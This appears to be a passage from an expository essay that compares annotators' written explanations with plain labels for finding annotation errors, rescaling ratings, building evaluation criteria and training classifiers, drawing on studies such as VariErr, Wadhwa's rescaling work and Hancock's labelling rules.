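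The last row is the least favorable result for explanations. Counting votes and breaking ties with Datamaps requires only labels, yet it ranked the errors better than colleagues who had read every explanation. In this dataset, finding errors didn't require explanations, although defining them did. A project could therefore run the second round on a sample to measure how common errors are, and use labels to decide which of the remaining items to check.

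### Predicting who will disagree

The Learning with Disagreements competition asks systems to predict disagreement among annotators. In 2025, 15 teams submitted predictions on up to four datasets. Their systems predicted the share of annotators who chose each label, the label each annotator chose, or both. One dataset was VariErr, but the organizers used only its first round, so a system could earn credit for predicting labels that annotators later withdrew. These withdrawn labels make up about 11% of the explained labels.

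In *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives*, the organizers, Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues (2025), write that explanations "consistently contributed to stronger performance" on the two datasets that had them. The teams' own experiments give weaker support. Nguyen and Dang (2025), in *twinhter at LeWiDi-2025*, took first place on both datasets with a system that adds each annotator's explanation to the text that person judged. They don't describe a different format for test items, so the model apparently read each annotator's explanation before predicting that annotator's label for the same item. Explanations often reveal the label, so the system may partly have read the answer from the explanation. Their comparison model also received the explanations, so the experiment doesn't show what explanations add.

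Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a cleaner test in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*. They showed language models ten earlier judgments by an annotator, with or without the explanations, and asked them to predict that person's label on a new item. Because the explanations concerned other items, they couldn't reveal the new item's label. The table shows how far the combined predictions were from the actual share of annotators who chose each label, when the examples reflected each person's usual mix of labels. Lower is better, and the two datasets use different scales.

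| Model | VariErr, without explanations | VariErr, with explanations | Paraphrases, without explanations | Paraphrases, with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.44 | 0.38 | 1.25 | 1.12 |
| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.36 | 0.44 | 1.38 | 1.39 |

Explanations helped in three of the six comparisons, made almost no difference in one and hurt in two. Each test set had only 50 items, so some of these differences may be due to chance. *Fine-Grained Perspectives* (2026) reports that models represent annotators' perspectives better when they also learn to write each person's explanations. However, its test set is also small, and it includes no significance tests.

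### Letting annotators argue

VariErr's annotators read one another's reasons but never replied to them. Other projects have used explanations as arguments to help annotators correct each other's mistakes. In *MicroTalk* (2016), Drapeau, Chilton and colleagues asked some Mechanical Turk workers to justify their answers to a difficult language task. Workers who had answered differently read these justifications and could change their answers. This improved individual workers' accuracy by 20%, and counting only workers who wrote complex explanations improved it further.

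*Cicero* (Chen, Bragg and colleagues, 2019) replaced the single exchange with a live discussion. Two workers with opposing answers see each other's written justifications in a chat window and can then question each other's reasoning. When workers judged whether a sentence supported a claim, discussion raised their average accuracy by 16.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for earlier methods of argument. On a task with many possible answers, based on the word game Codenames, accuracy rose from 66.7% to 98.8%.

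Collecting an argument costs more per item than collecting a vote, but Drapeau and colleagues found that their full procedure was more accurate than simpler voting methods at a range of budgets. When most workers misunderstand a question in the same way, one good argument might help, but more votes don't. Live discussion is harder to arrange because two people who disagree must be online at the same time, and the project has to pay both for their time. A project can limit this cost by holding discussions only on items where workers disagree.

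### Does the better writer win?

An annotator may change an answer because the other person is right, or only because the other person writes well. The accuracy gains suggest that, on these tasks, good arguments usually beat bad ones. But Schaekermann (2018) points out that such research has mostly measured correctness and assumed from the start that every disagreement can be resolved. When two readings are both defensible, accuracy is misleading. For example, one annotator of the LiveNLI pair about the wax models in a museum thinks that museums draw crowds. If "neutral" is the official answer and someone persuades this annotator to choose it, accuracy rises but a reasonable reading is lost.

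Persuasion is probably most dangerous when readers can't check the evidence. In an experiment on long texts, people who knew the text wrote convincing arguments for both a correct and an incorrect answer to each question. Readers who hadn't seen the text answered no more accurately with these arguments than without them, but selected passages from the text did help. Cicero's workers could see the disputed sentence throughout. Keeping only the workers who write complex explanations is also risky because it could exclude people who judge well but write little, or who are working in a second language.

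VariErr offers some evidence of how much label variation a majority vote would remove. Before the second round, each sentence pair had an average of 1.76 labels. When annotators decided whether to keep their own labels, 1.50 remained, but a majority vote of the other annotators would have left only 1.28. Explanations for Neutral labels account for much of the difference. Of the 153 that either the annotator who wrote them or the other annotators rejected, the others alone rejected 92. In those 92 cases, the annotator had reread the explanation alongside everyone else's and still stood by it.

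Nobody knows in how many of those 92 cases the author was perceptive rather than stubborn, but a project can use discussion without settling this. It can store each person's label from before and after the discussion, let people keep their answer, and ask those who switch whether they had misread something or had come to prefer another reading. It can then remove the early labels that came from misreadings and keep the others as real variation.

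### When crowds and experts disagree

Kutlu and colleagues used excerpts to ask who was right when crowdworkers disagreed with experts. They collected five crowd judgments for each of 4,991 web pages and compared them with those of assessors at NIST, the US standards institute that runs the TREC program. The workers' majority judgment matched the expert's on 80% of the pages.

The researchers then studied 200 of the pages on which the two sides disagreed. Two of the researchers first judged each page without knowing anyone else's rating, then looked at the expert's rating and the workers' ratings and excerpts. They reconciled their views in person and chose the most likely cause of each disagreement. The process took about 30 hours.

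| The researchers' verdict | 200 expert judgments | 1,000 crowd judgments |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the judgment | 51.5% | 51% |
| Human error | 21.5% | 37% |
| Subjective difference | 20% | 6% |
| Other causes, such as vague search descriptions or pages that didn't load | 7% | 6% |

When weighted to represent all the disagreements, the researchers' verdicts favored the crowd's majority over the expert 47% of the time. Assuming both sides were right wherever they agreed, the experts were right on about 91% of all pages and the crowd's majority on about 89%. Treating the expert labels as the truth would have put the crowd's accuracy at 80%.

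Most of the subjective differences came from standards like the one in the Norway spruce case. The rest were about whether a page is relevant if it only names or links to a useful source. Vague search descriptions, which the table counts among the other causes, also caused disagreement. One search asked for folk remedies for a sore throat, and the expert seems to have excluded anything described as a home or herbal remedy. The researchers agreed with the crowd on eight of the nine pages they checked for that search.

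The excerpts also suggested that about 27% of the crowd judgments the researchers agreed with were correct by luck. Some workers had chosen the right option but supported it with text from a different page. Across the whole collection, a program found 2,878 judgments (11.5%) with excerpts that weren't on the page. An accuracy check based on labels would have marked many of those as correct.

Excerpts are less helpful when a worker rates a page not relevant, because there may be no passage that shows this. Kutlu and colleagues had to guess more often in those cases, and a written explanation such as "this describes the disease, but the search is for the association's website" would have been more informative. They sorted the workers' errors into misunderstandings, missed passages, spam and ratings that contradicted the workers' own evidence. The experts had left only labels, so the causes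 of the experts' errors remain unknown.

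## Can explanations turn coarse ratings into finer scores?

Explanations can also add detail to a rating that nobody disputes. Two answers may both deserve "missing major" although one is much worse than the other. To recover such differences, Wadhwa and colleagues had GPT-4 assign scores from 0 to 100, a method they call explanation-based rescaling. GPT-4 follows a rubric, a written list of criteria with points attached, to keep the scores consistent.

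Their dataset has about 12,600 judgments of answers to 589 questions about 78 news articles. Three language models answered the questions, and two people answered some of them. The researchers chose the eight workers from 20 after four qualification rounds, and each answer received ratings from five of them. The workers also listed, by number, any article sentences the answer should have used. An independent reader checked 630 of the explanations and found 87% plausible, though the figure ranged from 74% to 94% between workers.

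### Five workers and one missing sentence

The rubric starts every answer at 100 points and makes these deductions:

| What is wrong with the answer | Points deducted |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 |
| It lacks one or more minor details | 5 to 30 |
| It lacks a major part of the information | At least 40, and more than 50 if it gives less than half of the correct information |
| It has nothing correct, only marginally relevant information | 70 |
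| It has nothing correct, although the article contains the information | 100 |

GPT-4 rescales only the two middle labels. "Complete" always becomes 100 and "missing all" becomes 0, because the explanations for these labels rarely contained finer distinctions.

One question was why inflation was expected to remain elevated. All five workers listed sentence 8, about housing demand and tight quotas, as missing from the answer, but they didn't all choose the same label. The table compares three ways of scoring their judgments. The fixed mapping ignores the explanations and gives every "missing minor" 70 points and every "missing major" 30. The expert scores are averages from three people who applied the same rubric by hand.

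| Worker | Label | Explanation, shortened | Sentences listed | Fixed mapping | GPT-4 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Missing major | Partially correct, but misses other factors | 8, 12, 13, 14 | 30 | 40 | 35 |
| 2 | Missing minor | Comprehensive, but breaks off before it has given all the key information | 8, 10 | 70 | 80 | 80 |
| 3 | Missing major | First sentence is wrong, and the rest misses other factors | 1, 2, 8, 12, 13 | 30 | 30 | 27 |
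| 4 | Missing major | First two sentences are irrelevant, and the rest misses three causes | 4, 8, 14 | 30 | 40 | 30 |
| 5 | Missing major | Partially correct, but misses the domestic factors | 4, 7, 8, 13 | 30 | 50 | 23 |

GPT-4 deducted 20 points for worker 2's judgment, which is within the rubric's range for minor details. It deducted 60 for worker 1's, which the rubric reserves for answers with less than half of the correct information. The two workers' scores are 40 points apart, as they were under the fixed mapping.

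The rubric normally gives a "missing minor" judgment 70 to 95 points and a "missing major" judgment at most 60, so two workers who identify the same omission but label it differently stay at least 10 points apart unless the scorer overrides a label. Wadhwa and colleagues show the same problem in the answer about the sherpas, where one worker listed sentence 15 under "missing major" and another listed it under "missing minor". Rescaling can still bring such workers' scores closer together. On another question, two workers listed sentences 17 and 18 under different labels, and rescaling narrowed the gap between their scores from 40 points to 30. The experts put the gap at 20 points.

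Rescaling can also give different scores to workers who agree. Workers 1 and 5 wrote almost the same thing about the inflation answer, but GPT-4 scored worker 5's judgment 10 points higher than worker 1's, while the experts scored it 12 points lower.

### How much do the explanations contribute?

The three experts rescored 145 judgments: 52 "missing minor", 53 "missing major" and 20 each of "complete" and "missing all". The next table gives the mean absolute error, which is the average distance in points from the experts' average score.

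| Method | All 145 | "Missing minor" | "Missing major" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mapping | 10.1 | 15.1 | 12.8 |
| 16 points off for each sentence listed | 24.2 | 12.5 | 25.4 |
| GPT-4 with the explanation but no rubric | 12.9 | 15.6 | 19.8 |
| Every label gets its average rescaled score | 8.4 | 8.7 | 14.1 |
| GPT-4 with the explanation and the rubric | 8.1 | 7.9 | 14.4 |

The full method has the lowest overall error, but most of its lead over the fixed mapping doesn't depend on reading each explanation. The method in the fourth row gives every "missing minor" 79 points and every "missing major" 51, whatever the worker wrote, and this already brings the error down to 8.4. When Wadhwa and colleagues ran the full method four times, its error ranged from 7.97 to 8.18, so its 0.3-point advantage over the fourth row on 145 judgments is weak evidence that it is better.

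The fixed mapping was also a weak baseline on "missing minor", because 70 is the lowest score the rubric normally gives that label. Changing the label's score from 70 to 79 cut the error from 15.1 to 8.7, and reading the individual explanations cut it only a little further, to 7.9. On "missing major", the fixed score of 30 did better than GPT-4. Using the better constant for each label (79 and 30) would give an overall error of about 7.8, lower than that of any method in the table. Those constants are chosen with hindsight, but a project could probably find similar ones by having experts score a few dozen judgments.

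The rubric seems to matter more than the explanations, since GPT-4 did much worse without it. It did worse partly because the experts also used the rubric, so without it the model had to infer their scale. The two prompts also differ in other ways, since the one without the rubric, as printed, includes the question and the answer but leaves out the list of missing sentences.

The best evidence that the explanations help comes from how GPT-4 ranked answers with the same label, which no fixed mapping can do. Wadhwa and colleagues measured this with Kendall's tau:

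τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Tau, here in a version that adjusts for ties, is 1 when two rankings match, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Between GPT-4's scores and the experts' average, it was 0.45 among answers labelled "missing minor" and 0.20 among those labelled "missing major". Ranking answers by the number of sentences a worker had listed did at least as well, with 0.49 and 0.35. GPT-4 saw those lists too, so much of the information it needed to rank the answers may have been in the sentence numbers rather than the prose. Wadhwa and colleagues don't report the obvious baseline, which would start from each label's average score and subtract a few points per listed sentence.

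The experts agreed fairly well within "missing minor", where tau between pairs of experts was 0.51 to 0.62, but within "missing major" it was only 0.16 to 0.25. Ignoring ties, the lower range means that two experts put 58% to 63% of answer pairs in the same order, when guessing would give 50%. One expert also spread the "missing major" scores much more widely than the other two. An explanation such as "Important information was neglected" may not contain enough detail for even a good reader to choose a score between 0 and 60.

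The test sample also makes the effect look larger than it would be in ordinary use. Wadhwa and colleagues deliberately included many judgments with the middle labels, which make up only 15% of the full dataset. If the sample had the full dataset's mix of labels and the errors within each label stayed the same, the average error would fall from about 2.2 points with the fixed mapping to 1.4 with the full method. Rescaling doesn't change the 85% of ratings outside the middle labels, including every answer rated "complete", so it doesn't separate good answers from one another.

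### Reading the explanation or judging the answer

The experts worked from the same material as GPT-4 and didn't judge the answers from scratch, so the test measures how faithfully a model converts a worker's judgment into a score, including any mistakes the worker made. One question asked how foreign powers were reacting to an election in Thailand. text-davinci-003 answered that they were worried about coups, but in the article it was a Thai candidate who was worried. One worker called the answer complete, so that judgment gets 100 points. Another noticed the misattribution but chose "missing minor", which normally gets at least 70.

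A test of quality would need experts to read the article and score the answers themselves. Researchers could then check whether the average of five rescaled judgments comes closer to the experts' scores than the average of five plain ratings. This test would be harder and more useful for comparing models.

Wadhwa and colleagues also measured agreement between pairs of workers, and the average tau was 0.33 for the original labels and 0.32 for the rescaled scores. They consider this a good result because they wanted a finer scale that keeps real differences of opinion. If the finer distinctions had been random, agreement might have dropped.

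But correcting differences in how workers use the scale should raise agreement. New disagreements within the labels may have cancelled that gain, but a simpler explanation is that rescaling could hardly have changed agreement in either direction. As long as the labels keep their order, rescaling can only change how a worker ranks two answers if that worker gave both the same middle label. With 11% "missing minor" and 4% "missing major", this applies to roughly 0.11² + 0.04², or 1.4%, of the pairs of answers. The two figures are therefore weak evidence of success or failure.

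A better check would select pairs of workers who chose different labels but listed the same missing sentences, and pairs who listed different sentences. A successful method would bring the two scores closer together in the first kind of pair and leave them apart in the second. The dataset already contains everything needed for this check.

### Corrections that don't need any text

If workers differ mainly in how strict they are, a developer can correct for it without reading anything. The usual method, described by Knowles and Lo (2024), in *Calibration and context in human evaluation of machine translation*, is to convert each rating *x* into a z-score:

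z = (x − μ) / σ

Here μ is the mean of that annotator's ratings and σ is their standard deviation. For example, under the fixed mapping, the lenient worker's ratings of text-davinci-003 in the Wadhwa study average 84 with a standard deviation of 28, and the strict worker's average 64 with a standard deviation of 40. A "missing minor" label is therefore below average for the lenient worker (a z-score of −0.5) and above average for the strict worker (+0.2).

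Z-scores and explanations correct different problems with ratings. A z-score keeps each worker's ranking of answers, so it can't separate two answers that the same worker rated "missing minor". Wadhwa and colleagues left a similar text-free method out of their comparison for this reason. Such methods are still a reasonable alternative to explanations when the aim is to align different workers' ratings, and a project could use both.

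*Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2013) reports that standardizing scores increased kappa between annotators by up to 0.144. That study used a different task and a different measure of agreement, so the figure can't be compared directly with the change from 0.33 to 0.32.

Z-scores rely on all annotators rating material of similar quality. If one annotator gets mostly excellent translations, subtracting their high mean makes those translations look ordinary. Knowles (2021), in *On the Stability of System Rankings at WMT*, warns that the annual translation competition WMT had moved away from the statistical assumptions behind its ratings, which puts its rankings of systems in doubt. For example, annotators began to score whole documents in order, so a batch often couldn't include translations from every system.

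A calibration set, which is a group of items that everyone rates, helps with this problem. Several annotators scored the same translations from 0 to 100 for the 2022 competition, and Knowles and Lo found that they used the scale very differently. This is also a reason to collect explanations rather than just ask for a score out of 100. That scale is finer, but one person's 70 may be another's 85.

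Good study design can make some of these corrections unnecessary. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (Riley, Deutsch and colleagues, 2024) analyzed nearly 140,000 ratings by professional translators, who marked each error as minor or major. A formula turned these marks into fine-grained scores without any free text. But this system has the same weakness as the four-point completeness scale, because one translator may consider an error minor while another considers it major.

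Riley and colleagues simulated repeated studies and measured how often a second study confirmed all the significant differences between systems found in the first. They recommend z-scores only weakly, because the largest gains came in studies that didn't follow their other advice. They more strongly recommend having the same person rate every system's translation of a given document, which largely cancels out that person's strictness. Z-scores remain common, and *Enhancing Human Evaluation in Machine Translation with Comparative Judgment* (2025) uses them.

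More elaborate methods model the annotators or correct an AI judge (a language model that rates other models' answers). *LLM-Rubric* (2025) predicts individual people's ratings from a set of rubric questions. *Bridging Human and LLM Judgments* (2025) fits a statistical model that brings an AI judge's ratings closer to human ones. It can also test whether particular features of an answer account for the gap, which a developer might otherwise try to learn from explanations. *Quantiles, Not Points* (2026) treats an AI judge's scores as ordinal ratings and matches their distribution to that of human ratings. All three methods need human ratings but not written explanations.

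### Explanations as a source of criteria

In the Wadhwa study, explanations also helped the researchers write the rubric, which may have been their more valuable use. The researchers first read 20 of the workers' judgments. Workers who chose "missing minor" often mentioned an omitted name or several small details, while those who chose "missing major" stressed how important the missing information was, and some said that half of it was absent. These patterns helped the researchers decide how many points to deduct.

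Writing the rubric after workers have explained their judgments lets a developer change it later and rescore those judgments without asking the workers again. For example, the developer might decide that omitted names deserve a larger penalty. This only works for faults that workers wrote about, so if the explanations discuss only missing facts, the developer can't use them to penalize poor organization.

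Zhu, Cuvin and colleagues (2025), in *AutoLibra*, automate the step from explanations to criteria. They work with AI agents, which carry out tasks such as shopping online or planning a trip. A person looks over everything an agent did and writes a comment, which takes less than five minutes. The method then has four steps:

1. A language model splits the comment into separate points and links each one to something the agent did. For example, it links the complaint that the agent "did not choose iPhone 14/15" to the moment when the agent picked an iPhone 16 Pro from a menu.
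2. A second model groups similar points into criteria, each with a definition and examples of good and bad behavior.
3. An AI judge marks each agent's work as good, bad or not applicable on every criterion.
4. A model compares these marks with the original comments. Coverage is the share of people's points that match a mark, and redundancy is the share of marks that match nothing anyone wrote.

The researchers tried different numbers of criteria and, of the sets with nearly the highest coverage, kept the least redundant. Coverage levelled off at about 6 to 10 criteria. It reached 88% on two sets of web-browsing tasks and 60% on a more varied set of simulated conversations. Coverage of held-out comments was less than 5% lower.

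Some of these criteria were more specific than the ones experts had designed. For one web-browsing benchmark, experts had grouped many failures as "navigation stuck", which Zhu and colleagues' method divided into four problems, including repeated actions and poor recovery from errors. But for the simulated conversations, the method produced no match for five of the experts' seven criteria, such as keeping secrets and following social rules. People comment on what they notice, so a serious but rare fault may never appear in 80 comments. The method also missed failures to interpret images, which made up 25% of failures in the experts' analysis, because the annotators had seen the agents' work only as text.

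Five of the researchers wrote the comments for all but one set of tasks, so the results show what careful specialists can provide and may not hold for ordinary users. People who checked samples of the models' work approved at least 90% of it on average at each step they reviewed, but they didn't check the grouping of points into criteria because that would have taken too long.

Criteria can also come from ratings alone. *AutoMetrics* (2025) builds automatic evaluators from feedback such as five-point ratings and thumbs up or down. The most direct comparison of written feedback and labels comes from Databricks, a software company that sells AI tools. Its method, *MemAlign*, turns experts' comments into general guidelines for an AI judge, such as evaluating safety by a user's intent as well as their language, and stores difficult cases as examples. In one test, written feedback did slightly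 better than labels with five or fewer examples, and the gap narrowed with more examples. Databricks concludes that labels alone could be enough for anyone who can collect more than a handful.

The test compared equal numbers of examples, so even the early advantage may disappear at equal annotation time. The test also covered only one criterion, the interpretation of technical terms. Databricks doesn't say whether people wrote the feedback.

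In a later case study at the same company, Nosov, Martinović and colleagues report that about 50 labeled examples cut AI judges' errors by 74% to 89% on the three criteria where the judges had disagreed most with experts. These figures overstate the benefit, because errors on the three worst criteria would probably have shrunk somewhat on new data even without the examples.

A developer can also show explanations to the judge directly instead of distilling them into rules. *The Governance of Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) collected five ratings with short explanations for each of 36 items. When its AI judge evaluated a new item, it received similar items with all five ratings and explanations, including the disagreements. The paper validated the judge against the mean of five human ratings, which doesn't test whether the judge learned how people differ.

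Rules seem to work better when they come with examples. Zhu and colleagues found that coverage fell by up to 30% when they removed the examples of good and bad behavior from their criteria, and Databricks found that its judge did worse without either the guidelines or the stored cases.

### Can experts write down what they know?

Detecting AI-written text is a good test of whether written criteria can transfer a skill, because some people are extremely good at it and can say what they look for. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, gave annotators 300 articles, half written by people and half by AI models. The annotators labeled each article and wrote a paragraph explaining their decision. Five annotators regularly used chatbots for writing or editing, and their majority vote was wrong on only one article. Four annotators without that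 experience read 60 of the articles and did little better than guessing.

The experts mentioned vocabulary in 53% of their explanations, sentence structure in 36%, originality in 24% and the style of quotations in 22%. One expert noticed that the models kept naming people Emily and Sarah. The inexperienced annotators also mentioned vocabulary, but they treated any fancy word as a sign of AI, whereas the experts knew which words the models overused. A criterion called "vocabulary" would therefore be of little use without a list of those overused words.

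Russell and colleagues paid each expert $45 to list their clues and organized the lists into a guidebook with examples. They asked two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, to classify the articles with and without the guidebook. In some versions, the model had to describe the evidence before giving a verdict. The o1 figures below are averages over the five sets of 60 articles.

| Detector | AI articles caught, without guidebook | AI articles caught, with guidebook | Human articles wrongly flagged, without guidebook | Human articles wrongly flagged, with guidebook |
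|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, verdict only | 71.3% | 76.0% | 6.7% | 8.7% |
| GPT-4o, evidence first | 42.0% | 78.0% | 2.0% | 10.7% |
| o1, verdict only | 63.3% | 46.7% | 5.3% | 0% |
| o1, evidence first | 54.0% | 45.3% | 4.0% | 0% |

In the first row, the guidebook helped GPT-4o catch seven more of the 150 AI articles, but it also led the model to wrongly flag three more of the 150 human ones. The improvement was much larger when GPT-4o described the evidence first, mainly because it had done so badly that way without the guidebook. Given the same guidebook, o1 instead flagged fewer articles as AI-written, missed more than half of the AI ones, and did not improve overall.

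Two features of the test affected the result in opposite directions. For the last set of articles, Russell and colleagues gave the guidebook to the model that wrote the AI articles and told it to avoid the listed signs, so it isn't surprising that GPT-4o with the guidebook caught at most one of those 30 articles. But the experts had already read the first four sets when they listed their clues, which gave the guidebook an advantage on those articles.

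The experts' majority vote still caught all 30 of the disguised articles. Either the experts relied on signs they hadn't written down, or they applied the written ones with better judgment than GPT-4o did. One expert, however, took informal language as a sign of a human author and caught none of the 30.

Pangram, a commercial detector trained on labeled text, did about as well as the experts' majority vote. It caught 98% to 99% of the AI articles, depending on the version, and wrongly flagged 2% to 3% of the human ones. Labels are unusually easy to get for this task, since anyone can have a model write thousands of articles and know where they came from. Explanations are more useful when someone has to justify a verdict, for instance before accusing a student of cheating. Russell and colleagues suggest that a language model could explain the verdicts of a detector like Pangram. Those explanations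 might sound convincing, but like the ones in e-SNLI, they would be written to justify a label that someone or something else had chosen.

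## Do models learn a task better from explanations than from labels?

Labels for detecting AI-written text take almost no work to produce, but for most tasks someone has to judge every item. For those tasks, an explanation might teach a model more than another label would.

Suppose a landlord wants a model to mark tenants' emails as urgent or not. The model describes each email by 1,024 features, such as whether it contains a certain word, and an email is urgent exactly when one particular feature is present. A label has two possible values, so it can at best rule out half of the remaining candidates. Finding the right feature therefore takes at least 10 labels (1,024 is 2¹⁰), even if someone picks the emails cleverly. If the emails are random and each feature is independently present in half of them, an average of about one wrong feature still fits all the labels after 10 emails, and it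 takes 17 emails to bring that average below 0.01. An annotator who writes "urgent because there is a leak" can identify the feature with one email.

An explanation can also show which word determines the label when the labels alone can't. If "leak" and "plumber" always appear together in the training emails, both words fit the labels equally well, however many such emails the landlord collects. A model that learns to rely on "plumber" could then misclassify an email from a tenant thanking the plumber.

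The example favors explanations because it assumes that the annotator gives the real reason, that the model can identify which feature the sentence refers to, and that the model starts with no information about which features matter. But a large language model already associates leaks with urgency. If it initially gives the right feature a probability of 1/4, the explanation supplies 2 bits instead of 10, and a few labels might supply the same information.

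### Guarantees, and what they assume

Theorists have proved that explanations can speed up learning in more realistic settings, though only if the teacher is reliable. Dasgupta and Sabato (2020), in *Robust Learning from Discriminative Feature Feedback*, build on a procedure that Dasgupta and colleagues introduced in 2018:

1. The learner predicts the label of a new item and points to an earlier item with that label as its reason.
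2. If the prediction is right, the teacher gives no feedback.
3. If it is wrong, the teacher gives the correct label and a feature that separates the new item from the earlier one. When the learner takes a zebra for a horse, the teacher might answer "stripes".

The guarantee holds if the items fall into *m* groups and everything in a group has the same label. For any two groups with different labels, there must be a feature that every item in one has and no item in the other has, and the teacher must always name such a feature. The learner then makes at most about *m*² mistakes, however many features there are. With 10 groups, that is at most about 100 mistakes. Some rules that a computer can learn efficiently this way are known to be computationally hard to learn from labels alone.

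Dasgupta and Sabato also allow for exceptions, such as penguins and platypuses, on which the teacher's answers can mislead. If there are *k* exceptions and at most *s* of them mislead in the same way, their algorithm makes at most

(m + k)((s + 1)(m − 1) + k + 2)

mistakes. For 10 groups, this limit is 110 with no exceptions, 375 with five exceptions that all mislead differently, and 915 with five that mislead in the same way. A misconception that annotators share therefore weakens the guarantee much more than the same number of unrelated slips.

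*Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees* (Xu, Nie and colleagues, 2025) extends the theory to free text. In its setting, an agent makes repeated attempts at a task and gets written feedback on each one, but never sees a score. The paper measures difficulty as, roughly, the longest series of attempts in which the feedback so far is never enough to determine how good the next attempt is. In one example, the solution to a problem has L steps, with S options at each step. The last column of the table gives the difficulty for L = 5 and S = 10, ignoring constant factors.

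| Feedback after each attempt | How difficulty grows | Five steps, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the whole solution is right | S^L | 100,000 |
| Which step is the first wrong one | S × L | 50 |
| How to correct the first wrong step | L | 5 |
| The full solution | Constant | 1 |

Most of the reduction comes from learning where the first mistake is, because the agent can then work on one step at a time. An annotator who can find a mistake but not fix it could still help a great deal.

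Xu and colleagues rely on three assumptions. Given a full description of the task, the agent must be able to tell how good any attempt is. It must also be able to tell whether feedback conflicts with a description. Finally, the true description must fit the feedback, on average, at least as well as any false one. Human explanations can violate the last assumption. If annotators choose answers for their charm but sincerely write that they chose them for accuracy, more explanations only strengthen the case for the wrong description.

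### Telling a model where to look

The first experiments with real annotators used highlights. For *Using “Annotator Rationales” to Improve Machine Learning for Text Categorization* (Zaidan, Eisner and Piatko, 2007), one of the researchers took 1,800 movie reviews already labeled positive or negative and highlighted the phrases that supported each label, about eight or nine per review. The researchers then trained a support vector machine (SVM), which here gives every word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a review. Training chooses weights to separate the positive reviews from the negative ones by as wide a gap as possible.

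To use the highlights, Zaidan and colleagues made copies of each review with one highlighted phrase deleted. For a positive review, they added the requirement

score(full review) − score(review without the phrase) ≥ μ

where μ is a minimum drop in the score. (For a negative review, the score has to rise.) The model should be less sure of its verdict when the evidence is missing. This constrains the weights, which the model still uses when it reads new reviews without highlights.

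Adding highlights to 1,600 training reviews raised accuracy from 88.5% to 92.2%, removing about a third of the errors. Highlighting roughly doubled the time per review for three of the four people timed and more than quadrupled it for the fourth. If it doubles the time, 800 highlighted reviews take as long to annotate as 1,600 plain ones. Accuracy was 89.3% with the 800 highlighted reviews and 88.5% with the 1,600 plain ones, a difference of fewer than two reviews in the 200-review test set.

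Once the project had plenty of labels, time spent on highlighting helped more than time spent on further labeling. Going from 800 reviews without highlights to 1,600 added 1.6 points. Highlighting half of those 1,600 added another 3.2 points and would take about as much time as labeling the extra 800. Highlighting the other half added only 0.5, so a project could save money by highlighting only some of its items.

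Researchers later adapted the idea to neural networks. According to Hartmann and Sonntag, the most common method adds a penalty to the usual training loss:

loss = label loss + Σ distance(aᵢ, âᵢ)

aᵢ records whether the annotator highlighted word *i*, and âᵢ is the importance the model gave it. Hartmann and Sonntag found almost no studies that compare ways of using explanations. In one exception, by Pruthi and colleagues, training a model to predict the highlights as a second task took more examples than using the penalty and worked slightly less well.

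The benefit may not depend on human judgment. *Automatically Generating Annotator Rationales to Improve Sentiment Classification* (2010) reports that automatically generated highlights helped as much as human ones.

### Poems about handwritten digits

Highlights can only point to something in the input. In *A new learning paradigm*, Vapnik and Vashist (2009) proposed a more general method for using "privileged information", which a teacher supplies for the training items but which isn't available later. This information can be an explanation, a comment, a comparison or a metaphor.

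One of their tasks was to tell a handwritten 5 from an 8 in images of only 10 by 10 pixels. According to *SVM+*, Gavrilov's (2012) slides based on the paper, an independent expert wrote a poetic description of each training image. The model received each description as 21 numbers, including ratings of how far the digit tilted to the right, how stable it was and how aggressive it was. Garg (2013) quotes a description in a similar style in *COS 511*, a set of notes on a lecture by Vapnik. It portrays the writer as "a sportsman or a warrior" of about 40.

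Such a description can improve a classifier that will see only pixels by reducing how much has to be estimated in training. When an SVM can't separate the classes perfectly, it gives each training example an allowance, called slack, for how far that example falls short of the required gap. With *m* examples, it must estimate *m* slacks as well as the weights. The new method, SVM+, predicts the slacks from the descriptions with a simple function, which leaves far fewer unknowns.

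If the teacher could supply the ideal slacks, the excess error would shrink in proportion to 1/m instead of 1/√m, where m is the number of training examples. Vapnik calculates in *Learning with Nontrivial Teacher* that about 320 examples could then teach a model as much as 100,000 ordinarily would. A real teacher's descriptions get close to this rate only if they predict which images are hard to classify.

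Vapnik and Vashist report that their method outperformed ordinary learning on practical problems. Vapnik's slides give detailed results for sorting proteins into families by their amino-acid sequences, with the proteins' three-dimensional structures as the privileged information. SVM+ reduced the error rate in 66 of 77 cases, and in 39 of them by a factor of at least 1.6. These results are weak evidence about explanations, because a measured structure is a much more reliable source of information than a poem.

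Lapin, Hein and Schiele (2013), in *Learning Using Privileged Information*, proved that an ordinary SVM can reproduce any SVM+ result if each training example gets a suitable weight. A poem about a training image therefore affects the final classifier only through the weight given to that image. They also found that weights learned from a large set of extra labeled examples gave better results than SVM+, so a developer with enough extra labels could do without the poems.

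### Turning explanations into labeling rules

Hancock, Bringmann and colleagues (2018), in *Training Classifiers with Natural Language Explanations*, used explanations to label more data. One task was to decide whether a news sentence implies that two people are married. An annotator might label a sentence "true" and explain that the phrase "her husband" is within three words of the second person's name. The method has four steps:

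1. A simple parser with 200 rule templates translates the explanation into several candidate rules, since it may have more than one possible reading.
2. Filters discard any rule that gives the wrong label to the sentence it came from. They also discard rules that label every sentence the same way or duplicate another rule.
3. The remaining rules vote on thousands of unlabeled sentences. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is from how often it conflicts with the others, and weights its votes accordingly.
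4. A classifier learns from the resulting labels. It can pick up patterns that no annotator mentioned and classify sentences that none of the rules cover.

Writing 30 explanations took as long as giving 60 labels, so the study allows a comparison at equal annotation time. The F1 scores, given here out of 100, are higher when a classifier finds more of the true cases and raises fewer false alarms.

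| Task | 30 explanations | 60 labels | Labels needed to match the explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Are these two people married? | 50.1 | 15.9 | Between 3,000 and 10,000 |
| Does this chemical cause this disease? | 42.3 | 32.6 | Between 1,000 and 3,000 |
| Does this kinase (a type of enzyme) act on this protein? | 47.3 | 42.1 | Between 150 and 300 |

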